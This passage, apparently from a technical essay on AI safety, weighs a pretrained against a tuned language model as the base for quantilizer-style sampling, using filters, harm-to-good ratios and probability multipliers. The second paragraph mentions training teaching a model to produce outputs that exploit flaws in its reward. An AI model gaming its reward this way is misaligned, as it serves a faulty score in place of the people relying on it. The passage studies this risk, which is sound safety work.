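The case for the pretrained model is strongest when only an exceptional output is worth having, the utility function can reliably identify one, and the harms are easy to detect. A filter can then prevent much of the harm that tuning would prevent. Suppose a filter removes half of a pretrained model's outputs, including all the openly malicious ones but none of the good ones. The probabilities of the remaining outputs double, which doubles both their contribution to average harm and the good mass. The ratio of harm to good mass therefore depends only on how much harm gets through. In the earlier example, with 0.01 units of harm left and a good mass of 1 per cent before the probabilities double, the limit falls from 200 to 1.

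Using the pretrained model as the base also keeps the guarantee tied to human writing. Huang and colleagues point out that the ideal result of KL-penalized training can raise an output's probability exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the increase can approach e¹⁰, or about 22,000-fold. A quantilizer built on the tuned model limits further increases but does not reverse those from training. If training has taught the model to produce outputs that exploit a flaw in its reward, such outputs may be common in the tuned model's distribution, and a utility function with the same flaw will rank them at the top.

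The case for the tuned model is stronger when the quality bar is moderate, the scorer is unreliable, or the harms are ones that a filter would miss but training has made rarer. A user who needs a sound plan for a town's traffic doesn't need the best one in 10,000. If 90 per cent of the tuned model's plans are sound, sampling from the top half requires a multiplier of only 2 and leaves plenty of room for selection. If 5 per cent of the pretrained model's plans are sound, sampling only from those requires a multiplier of 20, applied to a higher average harm.
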